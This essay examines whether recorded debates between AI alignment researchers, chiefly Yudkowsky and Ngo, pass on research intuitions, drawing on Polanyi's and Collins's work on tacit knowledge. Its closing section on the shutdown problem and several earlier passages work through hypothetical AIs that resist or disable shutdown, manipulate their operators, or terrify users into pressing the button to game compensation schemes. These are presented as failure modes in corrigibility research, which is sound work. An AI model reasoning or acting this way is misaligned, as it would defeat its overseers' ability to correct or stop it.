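# Recorded dialogues between alignment researchers as a way to pass on intuitions

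## The recordings and the disagreement behind them

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their makers intend, including systems better than their makers at most kinds of thinking. *What is AI alignment about* (2022), a blog post by an onlooker who doubts that such systems will ever exist, describes the worry that they might go rogue and harm people, perhaps humanity as a whole. Several alignment researchers have published long records of their arguments with each other, as blog debates, chat logs and podcast interviews. Their arguments draw on intuitions, meaning a trained readiness to see a new case as one of a familiar kind. Did the records pass those intuitions on, or mainly show how hard they are to state?

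The dispute is mainly between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, thinks alignment is extremely difficult. Ngo, who was at OpenAI by the time MIRI published their conversations, is more hopeful. Both often argue from intuition, and in 2021 they had little choice. They disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could learn and act across as wide a range of tasks as people can. No such systems existed, so nobody could settle the dispute by experiment. Yudkowsky also thinks trial and error will not help, because once AI is dangerously capable, a single mistake kills everyone. There were also few agreed results to appeal to, and MIRI's index to the conversations gives Yudkowsky's opinion that the field had made almost no progress on the problem.

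That leaves arguing from cases, such as how evolution produced humans, how a cat hunts, or what a language model can do. A case settles little when two people disagree about what it is an example of. Ngo and Yudkowsky repeatedly discussed GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and hardly disagreed about what it could do. But Ngo counted it as some evidence that a system can reason without pursuing aims in the world, while Yudkowsky saw it as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and therefore a poor guide to the systems he fears.

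### The records

An early record dates from late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* later combined the posts with a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

The 2021 logs are much closer to ordinary talk. MIRI set up private channels on Discord, a chat service, and invited researchers from other organisations to argue there with its own people. The first session was on 5 September, and the last messages date from 27 November. Besides Yudkowsky and Ngo, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Nate Soares and Rob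 Bensinger of MIRI also took part, as did Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky, the alignment researcher Beth Barnes and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work in the field.

Ngo and Yudkowsky typed to each other live, in stretches of about 90 minutes with a break for food. Soares moderated but mostly stayed out of the way. He called the breaks, suggested what their underlying disagreement might be, and occasionally asked one of them to paraphrase the other. Other members of the channel could read along and comment.

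Between sessions, Ngo summarized both sides of the argument in a shared Google document, and Yudkowsky went through the wording. Ngo's first draft said Yudkowsky believed that our alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this meant lying down and dying. He said he was describing where present efforts lead, and that people could still change course. Ngo rewrote the line to say that on our current trajectory the techniques will be very far from adequate. Soares then added a long summary because he suspected that some of Yudkowsky's points had not been understood.

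Yudkowsky described a flaw in the format in a note he added in November. He had arrived with things he wanted to say and Ngo with questions, so Yudkowsky looks evasive in the early parts.

MIRI edited the dialogues lightly, correcting typos and a handful of confusing sentences, adding paragraph breaks and links, moving some messages so that replies follow what they answer, and removing the names of people who did not want to appear. Bensinger names himself as the editor in *2021 MIRI Conversations* and credits Matthew Graves with help on the formatting. MIRI describes the logs as deliberately raw and as a complete record of the channels.

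The logs are not a complete record of what the speakers thought, and everyone knew they would be published. Ngo held back on geopolitics, partly because he found it a sensitive subject to make claims about in public. Yudkowsky refused to say in print what he believed GPT-like systems still lacked for general intelligence, because he thought a correct answer would help someone build it. This matters when judging the logs, since Yudkowsky deliberately withheld some of what didn't reach Ngo.

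The series opened on 15 November 2021 with MIRI's *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021). The last instalments went up on 28 February 2022, and MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) invited readers to put questions to five of the participants that same week. MIRI offered the series as text and audio. *Two Podcast Opportunities*, a forum post calling for proper readings with several voices, estimated its length at about 14 hours. Barnett (2025), in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, produced a version with AI-generated voices because he liked listening and knew of no good recording.

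Podcast interviews are a different kind of record, because an interviewer's job is to draw the guest out, whereas Ngo had a position of his own to defend. Daniel Filan started the AI X-risk Research Podcast in December 2020 to interview researchers about their papers, why they wrote them, and how the work might reduce the risk of a catastrophe that permanently curtails humanity's future. He publishes transcripts. Other interviews reach listeners who are new to the subject. For example, Yudkowsky appeared on the cryptocurrency show *Bankless*, and Bensinger posted a transcript.

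### Three terms

In these conversations, consequentialism means searching over possible actions or plans for those whose results score high, whatever mechanism does the searching. The term doesn't refer to the ethical theory of the same name. Yudkowsky's example is a cat chasing a mouse. If the room or the mouse's path changes, the cat moves differently but still usually catches the mouse. Ngo asked where in the cat the consequentialism is. Yudkowsky answered that it is scattered throughout, because evolution and the cat's own past successes and failures have adjusted many parts of the brain towards the same result, so no single part needs to contain a plan.

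Expected utility is a standard for choosing between actions. One takes each outcome an action might have, multiplies its value by its probability, and adds up the products:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

A raffle ticket with a one in fifty chance of a prize worth £100 to the buyer is worth £2 by this standard. Yudkowsky cares less about this calculation than about what happens to an agent whose choices fit no such scoring. Suppose it trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, ending up one apple short. He argues that whatever process trains a system to avoid such waste also makes its many small decisions work toward the same ends, and that this is where its power comes from. The system doesn't need to do any calculations or know what a utility is.

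A pivotal act is an action, taken with the help of an advanced AI, that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Such an act would be needed because one group's caution does not stop others from eventually building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky expects that, at best, a few careful groups will have AGI to themselves for three months to two years before the means of building a lethal one spread too widely, so he thinks the act has to happen in that time. His usual example is building self-replicating microscopic machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip AI systems run on. He does not propose doing this, but uses it to indicate how drastic an adequate act would have to be.

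### What Yudkowsky and Ngo disagree about

Yudkowsky argues that a pivotal act must need an AI that finds plans no human can find, because if people could carry out the act unaided, they could do it now. Such plans have many steps, which must fit together and work in a complicated world. An AI has to search powerfully to find them, and he thinks that such a search will not stay within the subject its makers had in mind. He compares hoping that it will to hoping to train a system that drives red cars superbly but cannot drive blue ones. The two skills are so similar that training for the first also produces the second.

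Yudkowsky's favorite illustration of why a general search would be dangerous as well as useful came from Soares. He compared a plan that reliably hits a distant target to a laser that refocuses itself in fog and corrects for mirrors in its path. In this analogy, humans who try to switch the AI off, or to point it at something else, are further obstacles like the fog and mirrors. On this view, it is odd to ask for a plan that overcomes every obstacle except us.

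Yudkowsky presents this as the default outcome. He insists that very little is impossible, and that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes two and two make five. But he doubts that anyone will learn how to avoid the default in time. He also asked readers not to report any one point as his main idea, and told Ngo that he dwells on consequentialism because his listeners kept getting stuck there.

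Ngo agrees that a very strong search would be dangerous and that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looks very hard, but he doubts that this is the first problem we will face. A system that has learned mainly to predict or to answer questions might understand the world better than we do and still lack most of the machinery for pursuing goals in it. He points out that humans developed under unusual conditions. Our genes carry so little knowledge that each of us has to learn about the world afresh, and our ancestors spent their time surviving and competing for power rather than doing mathematics. An AI that learns mathematics or science from the start faces much less pressure to survive and compete.

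Ngo set out his positive case on 25 September, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He observes that chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding all required far narrower programs than people had expected. He expects this pattern to hold until AI is superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research. He sees a continuum between memorising patterns and general intelligence, though he concedes that he came to this view only after the GPT models had appeared, which weakens it as a prediction. He mostly fears systems that learn by reward over long, open-ended activity, which seemed to him a long way off. In the meantime, he thought, AI could do much of the alignment research itself.

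The gap is narrower in places than these summaries suggest. Yudkowsky readily accepted that an AI could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before the world ends. He said that if a machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would drop everything else and work on that. But he would not class alignment research with theorem-proving, because alignment research requires thinking about minds and the real world.

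The sharpest exchange concerned an AI that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and leaves people to carry them out. Ngo thought this differed from an AI that pursues goals itself. Yudkowsky granted that it might be somewhat safer, but replied that it becomes the dangerous kind as soon as someone feeds it the actual situation. Asked whether training could at least produce a planner that spends 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will execute the plan, Yudkowsky answered that even 1 per cent spent on how to kill its operators is lethal if the AI can design microscopic machines.

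When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed on 14 September, Soares offered a statement of the crux, meaning the claim on which a change of mind would carry the main question with it. Should we expect a "longish regime of pre-scary cognition", long enough to study such systems and learn how to align what follows? Ngo thinks it quite likely. Yudkowsky had guessed at less than five years between AGI of roughly human ability and AGI that destroys the world if someone turns it up. (His quarrel with Christiano, which fills much of the remaining logs, is about how abruptly AI will progress.)

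Late in the second session, Ngo objected that Yudkowsky's claims about consequentialism, like the older claims about self-improvement, "defer too much to one very high-level abstraction". Yudkowsky answered that this might be how it feels from the inside "to not get an abstraction". He may have a real and usable intuition that Ngo, though a patient and able listener, lacked the training to take in. Yudkowsky himself suspects that people need exercises, which he has not managed to devise. Or his explanations may have kept failing because he had less to convey than he thought. He may have had a good abstraction, but more confidence in applying it to future AI than he could justify. The chat log would look much the same either way, so we cannot tell from Ngo's continued disagreement alone which explanation is right.

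## What an intuition is, and what would count as passing one on

Unless we know what a speaker was supposed to pass on, we cannot tell whether the listener missed something or the speaker had little to convey. An intuition is a trained readiness to judge cases, including unfamiliar ones, that its holder cannot fully put into rules. An experienced doctor uses one when suspecting a particular disease before going through the symptoms.

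An intuition is different from the conclusion it helps a person draw. Yudkowsky concludes that alignment is extremely difficult, and a reader could believe that purely on his authority. His argument for it is a series of claims, from the need for a pivotal act to the dangers of a powerful search, which anyone can inspect one at a time. Soares's proposed crux, about a longish period of AI that is not yet scary, is a single claim that a person could accept or reject without having the intuition.

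People use intuition to decide what kind of case they are looking at. For example, Ngo and Yudkowsky could have agreed on every general statement about search and still disagreed about whether to class an AI that only writes hypothetical plans with the dangerous systems.

Passing on an intuition therefore means enabling someone to use it, whether or not they accept the conclusion drawn from it. A reader who can look at a new safety proposal and find where Yudkowsky's worry applies has received his intuition, even if they think the worry is overblown.

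### Tacit knowledge

Discussions of this kind of knowledge usually start with *Tacit Knowing* (1962), in which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we know some things we cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may ride just as well with an entirely wrong theory of how she does it.

Polanyi explains this by how attention works. In any skilled act, we attend to one thing while relying on our awareness of many others. A blindfolded person groping with a stick at first feels it jerk against their hand. With practice, they feel the objects at the far end instead, and the jerks serve only as clues to those objects. Turning our attention back to the clues spoils the performance. If you say "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, for example, the word loses its meaning. Our knowledge of such clues is tacit to the extent that we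 cannot say what they are.

Polanyi thought that recognition works the same way as bodily skills, which makes his point relevant to arguments about AI. He considered a textbook's list of symptoms useless to a medical student who had not learned to apply it at the bedside. He also cites experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed some with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect a shock at the right syllables, but picked out the wrong ones when questioned.

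Polanyi thought teaching was still possible. A teacher can point to examples, and the pupil must discover through their own effort what the teacher was unable to tell them. Yudkowsky's cat, his red and blue cars, and Soares's laser are all examples of this kind, offered in the hope that Ngo will see what they have in common. On Polanyi's account, we should expect some of these attempts to fail even when there is something to see.

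It is less clear how strictly to take "cannot tell". LSE's *Tacit Knowledge*, a guide from a project on how facts travel, distinguishes two readings of Polanyi. The weak reading is that the rules behind a skill work without anyone stating them, and the strong reading is that nobody ever could state them. According to the guide, Polanyi moves between the two. The guide also reports an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who granted that people can know how to do a thing without knowing how it is done, but insisted that the question of how it is done must have an answer. He suspected that the phrase "tacit knowledge" lets people avoid looking for that answer.

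I think the suspicion hurts alignment more than it hurts cycling.

Cyclists show that they know how to balance by staying upright, even if they cannot explain how they do it. Someone who senses that a safety proposal will fail but cannot explain why has no comparable way to show that he knows something. The LSE guide itself says that connoisseurship passes quite quickly into delusion and charlatanry.

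### The laser study

Polanyi argued from examples. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how knowledge of how to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure, spread between laboratories. An electric discharge through gas at that pressure tends to collapse into an arc, so the laser uses pulses too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defence laboratory first got one working in 1968 and announced it in 1970.

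In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He asked at each one for the names of others. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a check of grant applications and a search of citations turned up no more. He interviewed people at all seven, usually with a tour of the apparatus, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread to Britain.

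Several people he spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got one to work. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. One visit was often not enough, and people went home, failed, and phoned again. Two of the people he spoke to described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the device.

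Some of this was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

But the builders also did not know everything that mattered. One developer had four conflicting theories of how the later version worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold it close to the top electrode, while someone with only the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, making the connecting lead too long for the laser to work. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins's later work, asks in what sense this was knowledge, since the early builders had copied the short lead without knowing that its length mattered. That is a fair objection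 to the word "knowledge", but visitors could still copy something from the apparatus that nobody would have thought to write down.

### Which kind of knowledge is a research intuition?

Collins came to think that he had been treating several different things as one. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid only because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in what bodies and brains can do, such as riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in that community, much as they acquire a language. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but it can't judge which finished loaves are acceptable.

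Collins holds that people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds of tacit knowledge, but that nobody can foresee how to spell out the collective kind. He adds that much of what the laser builders lacked was only relational. It had seemed deeper because all three kinds feel alike to the person who lacks them and usually occur together.

A research intuition probably mixes all three as well, and much of the trouble in the 2021 logs looks relational. Examples include Yudkowsky's secrecy about GPT-like systems and the mismatch between his prepared points and Ngo's questions. Text can carry relational knowledge, and a long written exchange with follow-up questions is a good way to elicit it.

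The somatic part consists of the habits of noticing that a researcher has developed through practice. A text could describe those habits and even prescribe the practice, but the reader would still have to do it. Yudkowsky's suspicion that people need exercises fits this part best.

The collective part would include a sense of when an abstraction helps explain something and when someone is stretching it too far. Ngo and Yudkowsky were disputing something close to this when Ngo complained of too much deference to one abstraction. If that sense belongs to a community, a transcript alone will not pass it on, and we would expect Yudkowsky's colleagues to have it and visitors to lack it. But outsiders would see the same pattern if the colleagues had talked themselves into a shared mistake.

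The laser study is a limited guide to alignment, which in 2021 was much closer to theory than to laser building. Collins chose his case partly because it was new and experimental, which suited his argument. He acknowledged surveys in which theorists reported learning mostly through formal channels, though he doubted that they knew where their ideas came from.

The larger difference is that a laboratory that had misunderstood its instructions found out when it switched the laser on, and could go back and ask. Ngo had no device on which to test his understanding. Nobody in the channel had built what they were discussing, so by the standard of the laser study they were all middlemen. Yudkowsky could reply that he trained his intuition on things that do exist, such as evolution and human planning. Even if he did, that leaves open whether the intuition still works when he applies it to future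 AI.

### Four measures

Without a working device to show whether an intuition was passed on, one has to test the person meant to receive it. One might measure four things, and a person can do well on any one of them while failing the others.

A receiver passes the restatement test if they can put the other's view in words that the other accepts. Ngo's summaries, which Yudkowsky corrected, were attempts at this. A medical student could pass the test by writing out the signs of a disease to her teacher's complete satisfaction, yet recognise none of them at the bedside and have no idea what her teacher will say about the patient. If she already believed everything she wrote, her beliefs would not have changed either.

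The answer-prediction test is whether the receiver can predict how the other person will answer a new question. Someone who has watched Yudkowsky reject twenty safety proposals can predict that he will reject the next one without understanding why. Similarly, Polanyi's subjects expected the shock at the right moment but misidentified the cue they were responding to. The test is harder to pass by rote if the receiver must also predict the other person's reasons, or if the questions are ones he could plausibly answer either way.

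The new-case test is whether the receiver can apply the intuition, unaided, to a case that was never discussed. A young doctor may pass it by recognising a disease in a new patient, even if her teacher would reject her explanation of how she does it. She may also fail to predict what her teacher will say, because what people say depends on more than their intuitions. For example, someone who shared Yudkowsky's whole sense of what GPT-like systems lacked might have expected him to answer Ngo's question about it, but he refused.

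Belief change is a shift in the receiver's own probabilities. A later paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), describes an unusually clear case of belief change without transmission. Physicists in Moscow had long claimed that sapphire crystals have a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million at room temperature. (A high Q means that a vibration dies away slowly, which is useful in the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors.) Nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. In the summer of 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q in either place.

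The Glasgow team nevertheless came home convinced, because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked and trusted them. They stayed convinced through three weeks of failure with a crystal the Russian had left behind, even after he told them it was not as good as he had said. They first measured a Q above 100 million in June 1999, after he had come back for another week. A member of the Glasgow team then reportedly repeated the measurement at Stanford, on an American crystal and with no Russian present.

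So the Glasgow physicists believed their hosts about a year before they could do the experiment themselves. Their trust happened to be justified, but a survey of their opinions in the autumn of 1998 would have suggested that the visit had passed on the skill, when so far it had passed on only confidence. Similarly, a reader who finishes the MIRI logs more worried about AI may have gained confidence in the researchers' views without gaining their intuitions.

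The new-case test comes closest to what transmission means, and the Stanford measurement is a good example of passing it. The test is much harder to run on an alignment intuition, because someone has to mark the answers. Doctors can check a diagnosis against a laboratory result. But if Ngo applies Yudkowsky's intuition to a new case and only Yudkowsky can say whether he did so correctly, the test measures agreement with Yudkowsky's judgement of the case. That would still be useful for showing whether Ngo can use the intuition as Yudkowsky does, though it would not show that the intuition is any good.

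### When the intuition is wrong

An intuition can be false if it groups cases that do not belong together. A false intuition spread through the laser network that Collins studied in the 1970s. A source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes in one design, along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both rough versions worked perfectly well. Collins estimated that not knowing rough electrodes would work wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

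Suppose a machinist had learned from the source laboratory to see at a glance which electrodes were too crude. He could sort new ones exactly as his teachers did, so he would pass the new-case test. If he then heard about the banister rail and stopped relying on what he had learned, his disagreement with his teachers would not show that they had failed to teach him. The laboratory that kept struggling with the exact shapes agreed with them and was worse off for it.

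In mathematics, an intuition can be sound in one area and misleading in another. A commenter on *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, a forum post of May 2012, describes moving from analysis to topology. Analysts naturally study limits by following sequences of points. Topology deals with more general spaces, and in some of them sequences don't capture every limit, so mathematicians need a broader tool. The commenter kept the intuition from analysis but learned where it stops being reliable.

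Ngo could be in that position too, since his doubts are mainly about the systems that will come first. He may lack Yudkowsky's intuition about search, or he may have it and think Yudkowsky carries it too far. His disagreement is consistent with either, just as another reader's agreement could come from understanding or deference. In topology, a counterexample can settle such a question, but a participant in the 2012 discussion pointed out that there was little actual AI to check intuitions against.

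### Muehlhauser and Goertzel

That discussion began with an earlier recorded dialogue, which ended with one participant blaming intuition for the stalemate. Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel began exchanging written messages in January 2012. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Goertzel chaired the AGI company Novamente and was working on OpenCog, a system he hoped would reach human-level intelligence. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opens with points they agreed on, such as that humanity is on a risky course.

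In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (April 2012), Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued about a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel replied that what is possible in principle hardly matters, and that in practice a superintelligence is very unlikely to have a stupid goal such as calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom also claims that certain intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Goertzel accepted that such aims exist but thought it did not follow that many agents would be likely to pursue them, because that conclusion seemed to assume that something like natural selection would produce the agents.

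Muehlhauser answered with much the same view that Yudkowsky would press on Ngo nine years later. He wrote that intelligent systems make plans to reach their goals, so a superhuman one would get around any rules its makers had added to restrain it. Goertzel did not think optimisation was the right way to think about such a mind. He compared this to a dog regarding a human as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but misses most of what humans do.

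On 1 May Muehlhauser wrote that they had reached diminishing returns, and referred readers to two papers. Goertzel ended the dialogue by saying that intuition had been guiding reason throughout. He thought Muehlhauser's side felt strongly that AGI would be catastrophic, but that its arguments established only that a superhuman AGI "might plausibly kill everyone". He admitted that his own position was similar, since he felt strongly that a properly raised OpenCog would turn out benevolent but could argue only that it might.

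The May 2012 post suggested that onlookers faced with this mismatch judge how reliable each side's intuitions are likely to be, based on how people came by them, how many people share them and how well each person's past intuitions have done. This is sensible advice if onlookers know what the intuitions are. One commenter thought that Muehlhauser had not quite understood Goertzel, and that some readers now believed Goertzel expected any AGI to be friendly, which was not his view. The commenter believed that a translator could have made at least some of Goertzel's intuitions clearer.

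Muehlhauser's messages support this. He wrote that he was still confused about why an intelligent system would call its goal stupid and change it. Goertzel complained that Muehlhauser was assuming a stronger claim than the one Bostrom had made. In these closing messages, neither tried to state the other's position and ask whether he had it right. So the dialogue ran into trouble at restatement, and that is early to conclude that two people's intuitions can't be reconciled.

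Another commenter concluded more bluntly that "intuition" was only a name for the limit of the two men's skill at conversation. On this view, when Goertzel blamed their intuitions, he meant that going further had been too hard for them. In Collins's terms, what they failed to share would have been relational, and better questions would have brought it out. Someone else replied that the communication may have been good enough and the ideas bad.

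The objection explains much of why Muehlhauser and Goertzel failed to understand each other. It doesn't explain why Goertzel could not fully justify his own confidence in OpenCog, since that didn't depend on the two understanding each other. He may have known more than he could say, or he may have been too confident. A more skilful interviewer might have helped him find out which.

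## The argument that the understanding needs exercises

Goertzel blamed intuition for the stalemate and left it there. Yudkowsky, stuck in a similar argument nine years later, could say why he thought his own intuition would not pass into words. He believes that some understanding comes only from working through cases, as it does in mathematics, and that conversation is a poor substitute for the work. He never made the argument in one piece. Its parts lie scattered through the sessions that Ngo and Yudkowsky held on 5 and 8 September 2021 and the one that followed on 14 September:

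1. One structure underlies many tasks that look different, such as proving theorems, doing science and taking over the world.
2. People who hear a formal description of that structure do not recognise it in new cases.
3. Yudkowsky came to recognise it by working through examples.
4. He does not know which examples other people would need.
5. So talking to them about it will mostly fail.

A person with a muddled idea could say the same five things, so the steps need checking one at a time.

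### Red cars and blue cars

People often ask Yudkowsky why nobody simply builds an AI that does one thing and not another. He thinks they ask because they don't see what the two things have in common, and he uses the example of driving red and blue cars to help them see it. He allows that someone might align an AI that drives red cars so that it refuses to drive blue ones, though by default it would still be able to drive them.

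The example is persuasive because we already know that a car's paint makes no difference to driving it. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about whether going from proving theorems to manipulating people is like changing the paint or like swapping the car for a boat.

Yudkowsky's evidence was that the human brain has regions for vision and for coordinating movement but none for designing cars. People design cars anyway, with abilities that evolved for other purposes. He also pointed to GPT-3. Hanson had expected machines to need separate training in many subjects. Yudkowsky had argued against this, and GPT-3 generalised even more widely than he had said machines would. Ngo agreed that this favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson.

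Neither piece of evidence fully supports the first premise. Evolution never selected humans for proving theorems, so a human who proves them has to reuse older abilities, whereas a machine that practises on proofs from the start does not. GPT-3's abilities carried over from one subject to another, but Ngo saw little sign that the pursuit of outcomes had carried over with them. The premise is therefore well supported as a claim about skills, but much less so as a claim about goals.

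Yudkowsky rejected that separation. On 8 September Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about its plans, the way the visual cortex is about the objects it recognises. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was asking for "nonwet water", since a plan is a path to an outcome, whatever produces it. He added that he felt helpless here because he did not know how to rephrase the point or which exercise would teach it.

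### Light off the water

The water comes from a story by the physicist Richard Feynman about students at a Brazilian university. In Yudkowsky's retelling, they had learned in class that "a medium with an index" polarises the light it reflects. (Polarised light vibrates mainly in one direction, and the index measures how strongly a material bends light.) They did not realise that this applied to water, and so that sunlight reflected off the sea would be polarised. "Look at the water!" became Yudkowsky's shorthand for what he wanted Ngo to do.

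He thinks his listeners learn a definition of consequentialism and then assume it covers only what fits that formal definition. They are like an inventor who has studied the Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine from physics courses, and sees no reason why his own machine should obey thermodynamics, since it isn't a Carnot engine. Each time someone talks him out of one perpetual motion machine, he designs another, until the design is so complicated that he can no longer follow the refutation.

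Yudkowsky also compares the problem to learning arithmetic. Some children see that 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 and realise at once that the order never matters. Others need to watch someone put apples on a table in both orders, and then try it again with banknotes in case the lesson did not carry over to money. He remembers adding 3 to 5 as a young child by counting "5, 6, 7", and thinking that some clever method might really get 7.

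On 5 September, Yudkowsky avoided his usual terms because they had confused people, and spoke instead of searching for states whose results get a high score. When he and Ngo resumed on 14 September, he suggested the simpler phrase "navigating a path through time", but admitted that it loses something. He also expected listeners to assume that it applied only to people who consciously picture the future.

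None of this is far-fetched. Polanyi's medical student with the list of symptoms has the same trouble.

But the pupils in these comparisons can check their answers by counting the apples or building the machine, while Ngo could not check his. Yudkowsky partly conceded this on 14 September, when he said that if the subject were thermodynamics, he would tell people that such a machine cannot work, and there would be no debate.

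Perpetual motion is also a poor analogy because thermodynamics rules it out, whereas Yudkowsky's view rules out very little. When Ngo proposed an AI that plans only for hypothetical situations, Yudkowsky called it a coherent thing to try to build, which no physicist would say of a perpetual motion machine. Someone who keeps proposing new designs may be making the inventor's mistake, or may be doing work that Yudkowsky thinks somebody must do.

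### The time-travel story

Yudkowsky's main evidence that exercises work is his own experience. For some time he knew two examples of powerful, general optimisation, human intelligence and evolution, but he says he couldn't see what they shared from those two alone. Then, in 2002 or 2003, he wrote a story about time travel that he never published.

In the story, the universe allows only consistent histories. If a traveller goes back in time, everything that happens afterwards must lead to the same traveller going back and doing the same things. This severely limits what can happen. The people who built the time machine die without anyone plotting against them. If they had lived, they would not have let that person travel or kept the loop open so long, so the history would not have been consistent.

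Yudkowsky told Ngo that the idea finally clicked with this third example. A process with no mind can steer events to a narrow result and remove whoever is in the way. He later tried to pass the insight on by asking other people to imagine an AI that makes paperclips as a broken time machine, which emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. He thinks it didn't click for them because they had not worked on the same problems. Ngo remembered a similar device, the Outcome Pump, from Yudkowsky's published writing and called it "particularly helpful" in his summary. Yudkowsky changed this to "attempted explanatory" and said that most readers had not understood it.

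The explanation has some merit. Anyone who writes such a story has to work out what consistency would require, whereas people who hear about the paperclip machine get only the answer. But the evidence is one man's memory, nearly twenty years old, of an idea suddenly making sense, and false ideas can also suddenly make sense. A machinist who had learned the laser laboratory's mistaken standard for electrodes might have had the same experience while working on his third electrode.

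Yudkowsky also made up the example that convinced him. Because he decided that the loop would kill its builders, he could learn from the story what his idea implied, but not whether anything real behaves that way. He told Ngo that a superintelligence would be nowhere near as powerful as a time machine, which could in effect pick the winning numbers in a truly random lottery. The story is decent evidence of how a person might come to have the intuition, but it is no evidence that the intuition is right.

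### Working through the shutdown button

On 8 September Yudkowsky named an exercise that might help. The learner repeatedly tries to invent an agent that lets people press its shutdown button but does not try to make them press it, and the teacher shows how each attempt fails. The learner is looking for a corrigible system, which *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2015) defines as one that cooperates when its makers step in to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist.

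Yudkowsky (2016) states the difficulty briefly in *Shutdown problem*, writing that even a goal like bringing someone coffee implies avoiding shutdown. A reader can accept this and immediately think of a remedy, which is to reward the agent for shutting down. The exercise begins with that remedy. Yudkowsky gave Ngo no figures, so the ones below are only an illustration.

Suppose an agent values running at 10 and shutdown at s, and that someone will press the button with probability p. Its expected utility is then:

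EU = (1 − p) × 10 + p × s

An agent gets 10 units from its work if it is left running and nothing if it is shut down. If there is a one-half chance that someone will press the shutdown button, its expected value is 5. Disabling the button would raise that to 10, so the agent will sacrifice up to 5 units of its own work to disable it, even if it has no fear of death.

The obvious repair is to give the agent 10 for shutting down. It then expects 10 whatever the chance of a press, so it has no reason to interfere. But suppose the button's battery is running down, and replacing it would take 0.1 from the value of the agent's work. If the battery dies, the agent keeps running and gets its 10. If it replaces the battery, it expects 9.95, so it lets the battery die. *Utility indifference*, an article about repairs of this kind, adds that an agent able to modify itself will not keep its shutdown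 function.

Setting the reward at 11, to make the agent care about the button, is worse. The agent then expects 10.5 if it leaves matters to chance and 11 if it presses the button itself. If it can't reach the button, it has a reason to frighten somebody into pressing it.

Setting the value of shutdown at 10 therefore seems the least bad option, but 10 is right only for a moment. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, which MIRI researchers wrote to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the agent's prospects keep changing. After a setback, running might be worth only 6 while shutdown is still worth 10, so the agent now wants the button pressed. After some good luck, running might be worth 14, so it wants the button left alone.

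The learner may then suggest compensating the agent for a shutdown with exactly what it would have gained by running. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a forum post that recasts the 2015 paper's results as casino games, illustrates the flaw in this. A gambler divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box he keeps. The casino has promised to top up the blue box to match the red one, so he puts everything in the red box. In the same way, the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If it controls drones all over the world, it won't make sure they can land safely after a shutdown, since it gets the same compensation if they crash.

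Matching the payment also gives the agent a way to cheat. Say that running is worth 6 after a setback and 14 after a success, and that the two are equally likely, so running is worth 10 on average. The payment equals the average value of running in the futures where nobody presses the button. The agent can arrange to terrify its operators into pressing after every setback, and only then. Running is then always worth 14 in the futures where nobody presses, so the payment is 14 too. The agent's expected utility has risen from 10 to 14 without any extra work. MIRI's researchers describe a proposal that failed in this way, with an AI that terrifies its user whenever something goes wrong.

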